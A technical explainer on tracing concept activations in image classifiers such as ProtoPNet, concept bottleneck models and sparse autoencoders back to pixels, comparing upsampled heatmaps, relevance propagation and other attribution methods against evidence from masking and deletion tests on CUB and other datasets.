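# Tracing Neural Network Concepts to Image Pixels

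## What it means to trace a concept to pixels

Concept-based image classifiers are neural networks that base their decisions on intermediate quantities with a visual meaning. A bird classifier of this kind first computes how strongly a photograph shows a red wing, or how closely one patch of it resembles a patch from a training photograph, and then derives the species from those numbers. Each number is called a concept activation. The explanation shown to users usually pairs it with a heatmap that shows where the concept supposedly appears in the photograph. Users rely on the heatmap to judge whether the "red wing" activation really responds to a red wing, so a wrong heatmap can mislead them even when the predicted species is correct.

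*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one decision by its network, ProtoPNet, on a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored woodpecker wing with a score of 4.392. A box on the photograph marked each match. The claim that the two wings look alike rests on the score of 4.392, which the network computed from 224 × 224 pixels. Tracing that claim to pixels means finding which of those 50,176 pixels produced the score and how much each contributed.

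### Prototypes, named concepts and dictionary entries

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, the backbone, which turns the image into a feature map: a coarse grid with one vector at each position. For a 224 × 224 image the grid measures 7 × 7, and each vector holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The network also stores ten part prototypes for each species, and every prototype is a vector of the same length. For each prototype and each of the 49 grid positions, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity:

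similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the vectors coincide, and the score falls towards zero as they move apart. With a natural logarithm and a negligible ε, the wing's score of 4.392 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0125. ProtoPNet keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities as the prototype's concept activation. A linear layer without a bias term then computes a weighted sum of the activations, called a logit, for each species.

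Chen and colleagues trained the network using only species labels, with no annotations of heads or wings. During training, they replaced each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species, so every prototype can be illustrated with a photograph. For display, they enlarged the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to image size, producing the upsampled similarity map, and drew a box around its highest values.

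In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took the concepts from people instead. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a list of named concepts and f maps only that list to a class. For birds, they used CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with annotated parts and attributes. Their g predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f was a single linear layer. A user who disagrees with a predicted wing colour can overwrite it, and the species prediction changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels by majority vote, so a crow counts as black-winged even in a photograph that hides its wings. A standard CBM also computes just one number per concept for the whole image, so it has no grid of concept scores to enlarge, and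 locating a concept requires a separate method.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither prototypes nor named labels. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use this form for the vector h of one image patch:

z = ReLU(W(h − b))

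Here W and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix rebuilds h from z. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of z, so only a few entries of z stay above zero for a given patch. Each entry is a candidate concept, which a person names afterwards by inspecting the images that activate it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) recounts that researchers developed SAEs mainly for language models and then applied them to vision, where the entries can correspond to object parts, textures or attributes.

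### Receptive fields and attribution maps

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the set of input pixels that can affect it. Each convolution combines neighbouring positions of the layer below, so the field widens with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived how to calculate it. Their *receptive field* library lists a field 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, a common backbone, with neighbouring positions 32 pixels apart. At that width, even a corner position in a 7 × 7 grid over a 224-pixel image can depend on every pixel, not just those in its own 32 × 32 square. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that most backbones in earlier prototype networks have a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. The lowest value was about 70%, for VGG19.

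A pixel that can affect a position in a feature map may still have little influence on it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* showed that the influence of pixels follows a Gaussian distribution and fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. The receptive field therefore limits which pixels can be evidence for a concept, but doesn't measure how much each pixel contributes in a given image.

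An attribution map scores each pixel for its part in one chosen number, such as a class logit or, as in the work of Han and colleagues, a single SAE activation. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them through attention. One SAE entry, which they labelled "Despair", had its highest activation on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. *ConceptScope* (2025) displays SAE patch activations as coarse segmentation masks, and for an entry like "Despair" such a mask would mark the floor instead of the pills. The size of this error will vary between entries, because some encode local information and others a broader context, as *Beyond Semantics* (2026) points out.

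### From pixels to concept, and from concept to class

A concept-based explanation links pixels to concepts and concepts to classes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) expresses both links as sums, where pixel contributions add up to the concept activation and concept contributions add up to the class logit. In ProtoPNet, or in a concept bottleneck model with a linear classifier, the concept-to-class link is easy to read off because each concept contributes its activation times its weight.

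The link from concept to class is easy to trace, which has made the link from pixels to concept seem somewhat more trustworthy than is justified. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the decision layer is linear, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two concern the step from concept to class. Whether a prototype reflects a part of a bird depends on which pixels activate it, and the linear layer has no bearing on that.

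A concept's presence can also be mistaken for its influence. *Why Fake?* (2026), which studies detectors of manipulated images, therefore separates maps of where a concept is present from maps of what it contributes to the prediction. For example, a wing prototype can match an image perfectly and still have a weight of zero for the predicted species. Tracing a concept to pixels means establishing the link between the pixels and the concept, and even a good trace does not show how much the concept mattered for the class.

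### Three questions behind one heatmap

People read one heatmap as the answer to several questions, even about the link between pixels and a concept alone. They may want to know how the concept's activation divides among the pixels, how removing a region would change it, or where a person would mark the concept in the image. The answers can differ even when the calculations are correct.

Suppose a concept activation equals a × b, where a measures the evidence from the eye and b the evidence from the beak, and both equal 1. An even division of the activation credits each region with one half. But removing either region reduces the activation from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects add up to 2, twice the total of the shares. With ProtoPNet's maximum, removal effects can instead be smaller than a region's contribution. Suppose two wings match a wing prototype about equally well, and the grid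 position for each wing depends mainly on that wing. The better match produces the score, but covering it barely lowers the score because the other wing supplies the new maximum.

Completeness is the property that belongs to the question of division. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced an attribution method called integrated gradients, requires the scores to add up to a difference between two outputs:

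A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F is the function to explain, x the image, Aᵢ the score of input i, and x′ a baseline such as an all-black image. If the concept activation at the baseline is zero, the scores add up to the activation itself. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that this makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, so that a pixel with a score of 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the activation. But completeness fixes only the total, so a map would satisfy the equation even if it credited all of the woodpecker's 4.392 to one pixel of sky or spread it evenly over all 50,176 pixels.

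Faithfulness is agreement between the explanation and what the network computes. Researchers usually test it by removing parts of the image, since removing a high-scoring region should affect the network's output. Localisation is agreement between the map and the region a person would mark. On CUB, it can be measured against keypoints for 15 parts of the bird's body. If a network relies on the wrong evidence, its map cannot be both faithful and well localised, because a faithful map would highlight the wrong region. For this reason, *RISE* (2018) rejects human-drawn boxes as a test of whether a map shows the true cause of a decision.

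*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied attribution methods to the concepts of trained CBMs and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. Either the networks used the wrong evidence, or they used the right evidence and the attribution methods failed to show it. The attribution maps alone are not enough to tell which.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, computed each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they knew the exact source of each score without attribution. They trained the model on the species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues and compared the highest-scoring patch with the annotated part, counting the patch as close if it lay within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. The patch was close to the part in 80%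 of cases for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every image of a species carries the same labels, so the head, which identifies the species well, predicts all of them. A heatmap that highlights the head for such a model's "striped wing" is faithful to the model but doesn't locate the wing. A better attribution method would not fix this, because the problem is in what the model learned.

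### The deletion test

The most common removal experiment is the deletion test, which RISE proposed together with the insertion test. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution score, highest first. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) describes removal as resetting a pixel to a baseline value such as grey. After each step, the tester runs the network again and records the output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) gives the usual summary figure, the area under the curve of output against the fraction of pixels removed. A small area means that the output fell quickly, which is evidence in favour of the map. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

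RISE measured the probability of a class. To test a concept map, researchers record the concept's activation instead. Han and colleagues did this with an insertion test, in which patches ranked by attribution restored an SAE activation better than patches ranked by their own activation values. The advantage was small but still present for entries whose activation is located where their meaning suggests. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored their concept maps separately on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotations. Separate scores are sounder because the two can diverge widely.

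The deletion test uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the curve unchanged, so the test cannot detect a failure of completeness. *Look at the Variance!* adds that the first few steps largely determine the result, and that deletion explores images near the original while insertion explores images near the baseline. A map can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other.

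Removing the part of an image that a person would mark for a concept can also test the concept itself. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part in images given to a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that passes the classifier a whole vector per concept alongside the visible score. The concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, and a mask at a random place produced half of that drop. The predicted species nevertheless changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blurred region mattered to the classifier even though the concept scores barely changed.

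### The choices open to a practitioner

Methods for producing concept maps differ in how much they change the network. The least invasive option is to leave a trained network unchanged and attribute its concept activations to pixels afterwards. This preserves accuracy, but the map depends on the attribution method's assumptions. Han and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the same SAE activations and found that they differed in how well they recovered those activations, so the choice of method needs testing too.

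A second approach restricts what each concept can depend on. With the 33 × 33 patches used by Saralajew and colleagues, the source of a score is certain to within one patch. Concept accuracy falls from 95.8% with an unrestricted ResNet-50 to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches, 84.0% with 17-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches. Very small patches miss shapes and patterns that extend beyond them.

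Another approach is to build a network whose computation decomposes into pixel contributions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this with B-cos transforms, bias-free replacements for linear layers whose output shrinks when input and weights point in different directions. For any given image, such a network reduces to a matrix multiplied by the pixels, so the pixel contributions to a concept add up exactly to its activation. The network must be trained in this form from the outset or converted to it. Because the matrix depends on the image, deleting a region also changes the weights on the remaining pixels, so the contributions do not by themselves predict the effect of the deletion.

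## Why the usual concept heatmap can mislead

Most prototype networks display their concepts with the upsampled similarity map that ProtoPNet introduced. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023) points out that four later networks (ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet) inherited the code that draws it. For concept bottleneck models (CBMs), researchers use general attribution methods instead. Both kinds of map can highlight the wrong place, usually for different reasons. An upsampled map can highlight pixels the network didn't use, while a CBM's map often looks odd because the network itself used the wrong pixels.

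### From a 7 × 7 grid to a box

ProtoPNet starts with the similarity between one prototype and each of the 49 positions in the feature map. It enlarges this grid to 224 × 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which draws a smooth surface through the 49 values. It then keeps only the pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all. Carmichael and colleagues report that it keeps 5% of the pixels, while *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) reports 10%.

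Each grid position corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. A 5% cut-off keeps about 2,500 pixels, the area of roughly two and a half grid positions. All the finer detail in the heatmap comes from interpolation. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) therefore warns that any gradient a viewer sees in the overlay is probably an artefact of the interpolation. Carmichael and colleagues add that the smooth surface leads non-experts to believe that every pixel has its own estimated score.

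Because the cut-off is a percentile, it keeps the same number of pixels however well the prototype matches, so even a prototype with no counterpart in the photograph gets a box. And if a distant grid position matches the prototype almost as well as the best one, the rectangle has to enclose both positions and everything between them. ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, avoids this by setting every position except the best one to zero before it enlarges the grid.

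Chen and colleagues justified the enlargement by noting that the grid of similarities preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output. It does, because ProtoPNet computes one similarity for each position of that output. But the heatmap also depends on the convolutional output preserving the layout of the image, which the similarity calculation doesn't ensure. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive fields, which would help to check this assumption, but never uses them.

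### A pixel that moves to the opposite corner

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) showed with a very small network that the assumption can fail. The network consists only of two convolutional layers. Each layer has a 3 × 3 kernel, with a weight of one at the top left and zeros everywhere else, and pads its input with a one-pixel border of zeros. The first layer moves its kernel one pixel at a time (stride 1), and the second two pixels at a time (stride 2).

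A kernel of this form copies the value one step up and one to the left of its centre. In the first layer, this moves every value one step down and one to the right, so a bright pixel in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 image arrives in the middle. The second layer places its kernel at only four positions, centred on the corners of the grid. At the bottom right corner it copies the middle value, and at the other three it copies a zero from the border, whatever the image contains. The table shows the bright pixel's path through the network and the result enlarged by linear interpolation.

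| Stage | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After the first layer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After the second layer (2 × 2) | 0, 0 | (none) | 0, 1 |
| Enlarged to 3 × 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The enlarged map is brightest at the bottom right, although the output depends only on the pixel at the top left. That pixel is at the far corner of the bottom right output's receptive field. In a larger network, the same mechanism could shift the highlighted area much further. A shift of one position in the last layers of a ResNet-50 corresponds to 32 pixels of the image, so a few lopsided kernels there would be enough to make the heatmap highlight a bird's back when the network is responding to its head.

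Carmichael and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a layer swaps the rows and columns of the feature map. If that layer came last in ProtoPNet's backbone, the network would produce the same concept activations, because the maximum over 49 positions does not depend on their order, and so it would predict the same species. Only the heatmap would change, flipping along its diagonal. ProtoPNet's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its heatmaps highlight the right part of the image.

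### The properties that fail

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of axioms, which is stricter than requiring it to agree with what the network computes. They found that ProtoPNet's maps violate several of these axioms.

The heatmap doesn't guarantee completeness, which requires the pixel values to add up to the concept's activation. ProtoPNet takes that activation from a single grid position, but the heatmap shows values from all 49. For the woodpecker's wing, which scores 4.392, about a thousand pixels near the peak would each have a value close to 4.392, for a total of roughly 4,500. Dividing every value by a constant could correct the total, but it would still give credit to positions that did not have the maximum value.

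The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any pixel that has no effect on the output. In the small network, the bottom right pixel has no effect but receives the highest score. This failure matters most to someone reading a heatmap, because the highlighted region may be irrelevant.

Sensitivity is the converse requirement that a pixel whose change alters the output must not score zero. Wolf and colleagues trace the violation to the percentile cut-off, which removes the scores of most pixels whether or not they matter. Showing the whole map would avoid that cause, but in the small network the one pixel that matters scores zero even before any cut-off.

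Their objection about linearity is weaker. They argue that ProtoPNet's logarithm breaks the linear link between the distances and the class logits, which is true for a map of distances. But Chen and colleagues enlarge a map of similarities, which ProtoPNet computes from the distances using the logarithm, and each logit is a weighted sum of the highest similarities.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the maps on trained networks. They took the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and removed pixels in the order given by a map. Removing important pixels should increase the distance quickly. For a ResNeXt50 backbone on CUB, their measure of this increase was 0.0004 with ProtoPNet's map and 3.72 with ProtoPFaith, their own attribution method. Part of this gap may arise because ProtoPFaith can pick out the most influential pixels anywhere in the image,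 while ProtoPNet's enlarged grid ranks whole neighbourhoods. Even so, removing the pixels that ProtoPNet's map ranked highest hardly changed the distance.

### How well trained networks preserve position

People who use upsampled maps can reply that nobody trains a network with such kernels. They can argue that trained networks tend to keep evidence near its original place, so the enlarged grid is a reasonable approximation.

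This defence has some merit. If a bird moves 32 pixels to the right, its activations in the feature map move one position to the right, apart from effects at the border. The small network also behaves this way, so the property does not rule out a constant displacement. But a constant displacement would make every box miss in the same direction, and users would probably notice after enough photographs. The research on effective receptive fields also supports the defence, since it found that a pixel's influence is usually strongest near the centre of the field.

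The counterexample shows that convolution alone does not guarantee that a concept keeps its position, so an enlarged grid needs testing on the network that produced it. Because Wolf and colleagues chose the weights by hand, it does not show that a ResNet-50 trained on birds moves concepts.

A trained network can also combine evidence from many parts of the image without displacing it. Most of the backbones that Carmichael and colleagues examined can draw on the whole image, so anyone who draws a box around 5% of it is assuming that the other 95% contributed little. Sacha and colleagues found that changing only pixels outside the box could lower the prototype's activation and move the box.

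Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how much the problem matters in practice. They compared upsampled maps with two methods that trace a similarity back through the network's layers: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). For each method, they deleted up to 2% of the pixels, highest scores first, and recorded how much of the similarity remained at the original grid position. For ProtoTree's prototypes on uncropped CUB photographs, the remaining similarity, averaged over the deletion steps, was 98% with upsampled maps and 77% with PRP. Deleting the square under the best match, which covers almost exactly 2% of the image, therefore barely reduced the similarity.

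They then counted the prototypes that appeared to lie on the background, meaning that less than 5% of their highlighted pixels fell on the bird. Upsampling placed 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background, compared with 8.7% for SmoothGrad and 0.5% for PRP. For the matching patches in test photographs, the figures were 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%. Someone who relied on the upsampled maps would have concluded that a third of the prototypes had learned branches and sky. PRP also did better in the deletion test, so it is unlikely to be merely highlighting birds wherever they are.

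The results for ProtoPNet were much closer. With a ResNet-50 backbone, upsampling placed 2.0% of prototypes on the background and PRP placed 1.3% there. But ProtoPNet trains on photographs cropped to the bird, and Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping leaves little background for an inaccurate map to highlight. This count also would not detect a map that stays on the bird but highlights the wing instead of the head.

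One study's deletion test supports the usual heatmap. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the pixels, as ranked by PRP, reduced the average similarity to below a fifth of its original value. With VGG19 it took about 7%, even though VGG19 has the smaller theoretical receptive field. This suggests that a small number of pixels can carry most of the evidence. But ProtoPNet's similarity score falls steeply near a perfect match. Increasing the squared distance from 0.0125 to 0.125 halves the score, although the squared distance between two vectors of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 can reach 128. A small disturbance can therefore remove most of the similarity without removing most of the evidence. Wolf and colleagues, who used distances instead of similarity scores, concluded that prototypes depend on most of the image. The two studies used different backbones and attribution methods,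 so how much of the image carries the evidence remains unsettled.

### Named concepts that draw on the wrong region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* gave the first warning for concept bottleneck models. It computed attribution maps for bird concepts on training images where the networks had predicted those concepts correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of three attribution methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The result was the same whether the concept predictor was trained jointly with the species classifier or independently, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

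These were individual examples, and the authors themselves believed that existing saliency methods (their term for attribution methods) may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the work with another attribution method and added a measurement. They trained a VGG-16 network on CUB and applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score back layer by layer while keeping the total constant. The relevance again covered most of the bird, often peaking at the eye. Concepts with similar scores also had similar maps. In one photograph, the network predicted a brown crown and pointed wings, each with more than 99% confidence, and both predictions appeared to depend on much the same pixels.

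They measured the error as the distance between the highest-scoring pixel and the annotated centre of the body part. With LRP, it averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Integrated gradients did about a third worse for most parts, and a plain gradient did about as well as LRP. The centre of such an image is on average 114 pixels from a random point within it, so always pointing at the centre would do nearly as well as LRP, or perhaps better, since photographers tend to put the bird in the middle. The network itself predicted 96.85% of the concept labels correctly.

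Both studies depend on attribution methods, so neither can settle whether the maps or the networks were at fault. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided the problem by changing the images and watching the concept predictions. They defined a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict it, and they measured in three ways whether a network depends on anything else:

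- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in a concept's prediction that an adversarial search can cause by altering only pixels outside the local region.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference in a concept's prediction between two real images that carry the same label for that concept.
- **Locality masking** compares the effect of blacking out the concept's own region with the effect of blacking out the region of an unrelated concept.

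Raman and colleagues began with artificial images that had a triangle or a square at each of one to eight locations. The shapes were independent of each other, so the network could not learn to predict one from another. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy. Locality leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, was nevertheless at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in all the seven-layer networks. When they held the receptive field constant, leakage was still 1.0 for seven layers, which suggests that depth is the main cause.

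High leakage shows that pixels outside the correct region can change a prediction under attack, but not that they normally do. In the masking test, the seven-layer network's predictions changed by 0.500 when the black patch covered the right shape and by 0.052 when it covered another shape. So even a network with the worst possible leakage score relied mainly on the correct region without an attack.

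The result was different for the birds. Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around a part's annotated centre, up to 30% of the image width, except for pixels closer to another part. Hiding the relevant part changed the concept predictions by an average of 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. Masks filled with average values instead of black gave similar results. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, so hiding the relevant object made more of a difference there.

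Newer CBMs did not close this gap on CUB. Predictions from concept embedding models changed by 0.035 when the relevant part was removed and by 0.034 when an unrelated part was removed. For probabilistic CBMs, the changes were 0.008 and 0.007. Raman and colleagues regard these variants as promising, partly because they had lower leakage on the artificial images, but on the bird images their predictions barely respond when the relevant part disappears.

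This evidence removes much of the doubt about attribution methods, at least for CUB, because neither the masking test nor the patch experiments of Saralajew and colleagues use attribution maps. In the patch experiments, the bird's head predicted most wing and tail concepts. So when a map for "tail colour" highlights a bird's head or chest, the network may well have used those regions.

### What the labels allow a network to learn

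CUB's species-wide labels help explain why. Furby and colleagues mention the mallard, whose males and females look different but share one set of labels. When a branch hides a bird's tail, a network can reproduce the tail-colour label only from other parts of the bird. Raman and colleagues suggest this as one reason confident predictions about the tail hardly changed even under large masks.

They also derived a bound on how well a predictor can do without looking at a concept's own region. Suppose that a network already predicts some other concepts perfectly. Suppose further that s of their values each imply the value of the missing concept with probability at least 1 − α, and that each of these clues occurs in at least a fraction β of images. Then there is a predictor that uses only the clues and has an error of at most:

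error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that none of s independent clues is present. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error is below 5%. Species-wide labels are an extreme case, since any evidence that identifies the species determines all 112 concepts. The bound shows only that such a predictor exists. Training might still find one that relies on the right part, but the concept labels would do little to favor that solution.

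*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial photographs of three playing cards to test the effect of labels. The concepts were the cards, and the class was the rank of the hand in three-card poker. The cards were drawn at random in one dataset and chosen to balance the classes in another. In the third, every hand of a given rank contained the same three cards, to copy the labelling of CUB. All the cards named in the labels were visible, so hidden objects could not influence the result.

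The networks predicted more than 99.9% of the concepts correctly on all three datasets. In the first two, LRP usually placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the correct card, where an even spread over the three cards would give 33%. In the third, which used fixed hands, the correct card received a low share for most concepts. The two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn which card belonged to which label. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its map highlighted the correct card.

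LRP usually found the right card when the hands varied, so the method can locate concepts in a bottleneck model. Its failure with fixed hands must therefore come largely from the training data. Concept accuracy, the usual measure of quality, does not reveal this failure, since the networks trained on fixed hands had the highest accuracy, at 99.99%.

Furby and colleagues also tested real images, using CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays with separate labels for each image. They compared the maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. For several findings, the maps for individual X-rays fell largely within the outlines. Across the dataset, however, even the best concept had slightly less than 40% of its positive relevance inside them. When they kept only X-rays with one fixed combination of findings, the maps for all the findings in an image looked nearly the same. This comparison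 is harder to interpret than the one with cards, because the restricted datasets were much smaller and their networks predicted only 58% to 64% of concepts correctly, compared with 75% for the full dataset.

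## Tracing concepts in a network that is already trained

Users can trace a trained network's concepts to pixels without changing the network by applying an attribution method to a concept activation instead of a class score. Depending on the method, this takes from a fraction of a second, for one backward pass through the network, to about 90 minutes of computation per image. Before choosing a method, the user has to decide which number it should explain.

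### Choosing the number

ProtoPNet passes the highest of its 49 similarities to the classifier, so a pixel map that explains this maximum explains a value used in the decision. But a method that works backwards from the maximum starts at a single grid position, so if a photograph shows two wings, the map covers the evidence for the better match and omits the other wing.

Explaining the sum of the scores over all positions would include both wings, along with every weak match. Suppose the wing prototype scores 4.392 at its best position and 0.2 at each of the other 48. The sum is about 14, and more than two thirds of it comes from positions that barely resemble a wing.

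Many methods instead use a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activation space that researchers derive from many example images. The concept activation of an image patch is the dot product of the patch's own vector with the concept vector. Researchers often average these activations over all patches to summarize the whole image. Goldberg and colleagues tested how well such summaries detect concepts in transformers, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect detection. On COCO photographs, with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the highest patch activation alone scored 0.83 and the average over patches scored 0.67. On OpenSurfaces, whose concepts include materials, the scores were 0.57 and 0.51.

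The average does worse because most patches carry little usable signal. Even in the best layers for OpenSurfaces, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. Goldberg and colleagues call the few patches with extreme scores SuperActivators and attribute their scores to attention. They prove that an attention head which reads and writes along a concept's direction widens the gaps between patch scores from layer to layer, and that the gaps between the highest scores can grow fastest.

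To locate a concept in an image, the approach averages the vectors of that image's SuperActivators and uses the result as a local target instead of the global concept vector. An attribution method then explains the patches' average alignment with that target. With the global vector, nine attribution methods reached F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.49 against the annotated objects in COCO. The local target matched or improved the score for all nine and also improved the insertion and deletion results.

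However, the local target changes what the map explains. The strongest patches on a person may also encode a red shirt or the kitchen in the background, and the map includes whatever makes other patches resemble them. Insertion and deletion measure alignment with the target, so if each map is scored on its own target, part of the gain may come from an easier target. An image's patches usually align better with an average of some of their own vectors than with a vector from thousands of other images. The comparison also covered only images that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so it did not test false detections. A user who wants to explain the concept activation itself can keep the global vector and attribute its dot product with the strongest patch.

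### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Furby and colleagues applied to concept bottleneck models, is among the cheapest methods. It assigns the number to be explained to the neuron that produced it, as that neuron's relevance. It then divides the relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The share that passes from neuron j to its input i is:

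share = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, aᵢ the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ the weight between them, and zⱼ the sum of all contributions to neuron j. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero.

Suppose a concept activation of 6 depends on two neurons. An eye neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 4. A beak neuron has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. With a negligible ε, their relevances are 4 and 2. If two pixels contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to the eye neuron, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance, or 3 and 1. If two other pixels contributed equally to the beak neuron, they receive 1 each. The four pixel scores add up to the concept activation of 6, so completeness holds.

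In a real network, the total relevance is not preserved exactly. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 4 and −3.9, which sum to 0.1. Without ε, the inputs would receive relevances of 40 and −39. With ε = 0.01, they receive about 36.4 and −35.5, so about 9% of the neuron's relevance is lost. Bias terms also absorb relevance, because they contribute to a neuron's value without coming from any pixel.

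LRP can produce different maps for the same concept activation depending on which rules the user chooses, and the network's weights don't determine which map is right. In a network whose only non-linearity is ReLU, the ε-rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, which often produces noisy maps. Practitioners therefore use other rules in some layers, such as rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately.

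### Starting from one prototype or one concept

Gautam and colleagues adapted LRP to prototype networks and called the method prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). The backward pass starts at the grid position with the highest similarity and sets the relevance of every other position to zero. It then passes the relevance back through the network's actual connections. If a layer had swapped the rows and columns of the feature map, as in the example of Carmichael and colleagues, the backward pass would reverse the swap and reach the correct pixels.

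The prototype layer needs its own rule for dividing relevance, one that favours the entries where the two vectors being compared nearly match. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, so an entry that matches perfectly contributes nothing. Dividing relevance in proportion to these terms would therefore give the most relevance to the entries that match worst.

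Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat and colleagues, applies the same idea to concepts inside an ordinary classifier. CRP passes relevance from the class score back to a chosen layer, keeps only the part that belongs to one concept, and passes that part back to the pixels. Each further concept requires another partial backward pass. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) used CRP to split the evidence for a flamingo into separate maps for "feather", "red color" and "water".

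CRP normally starts at a class, so its map shows how the concept contributed to that class. If the chosen layer feeds an average over positions and then a linear classifier, the relevance at each position is proportional to the activation there, so the map has the same shape as a map of the concept's summed activation. In earlier layers, later computations can weight the positions differently, and the same concept can have different maps for two species. Starting the backward pass at the concept avoids both effects. Dreyer and colleagues also treated each neuron as a concept. If a neuron responds to both feathers and foliage, its map will mix the evidence for the two, even if the backward pass works well.

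### Combining relevance with named concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) names concepts automatically. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. The concept vector for each attribute is the average activation of 100 outlined regions minus the average for 100 regions that show other concepts.

ConEx then computes two maps on the network's feature map. One shows where the activations align with the concept vector, and the other uses LRP to show where the concept's channels contributed to the class. Multiplying them removes places where the concept is present but irrelevant, as well as places that matter to the class for other reasons. To combine several concepts into one map, ConEx masks each concept's region in turn and weights the concept by how much the class probability falls.

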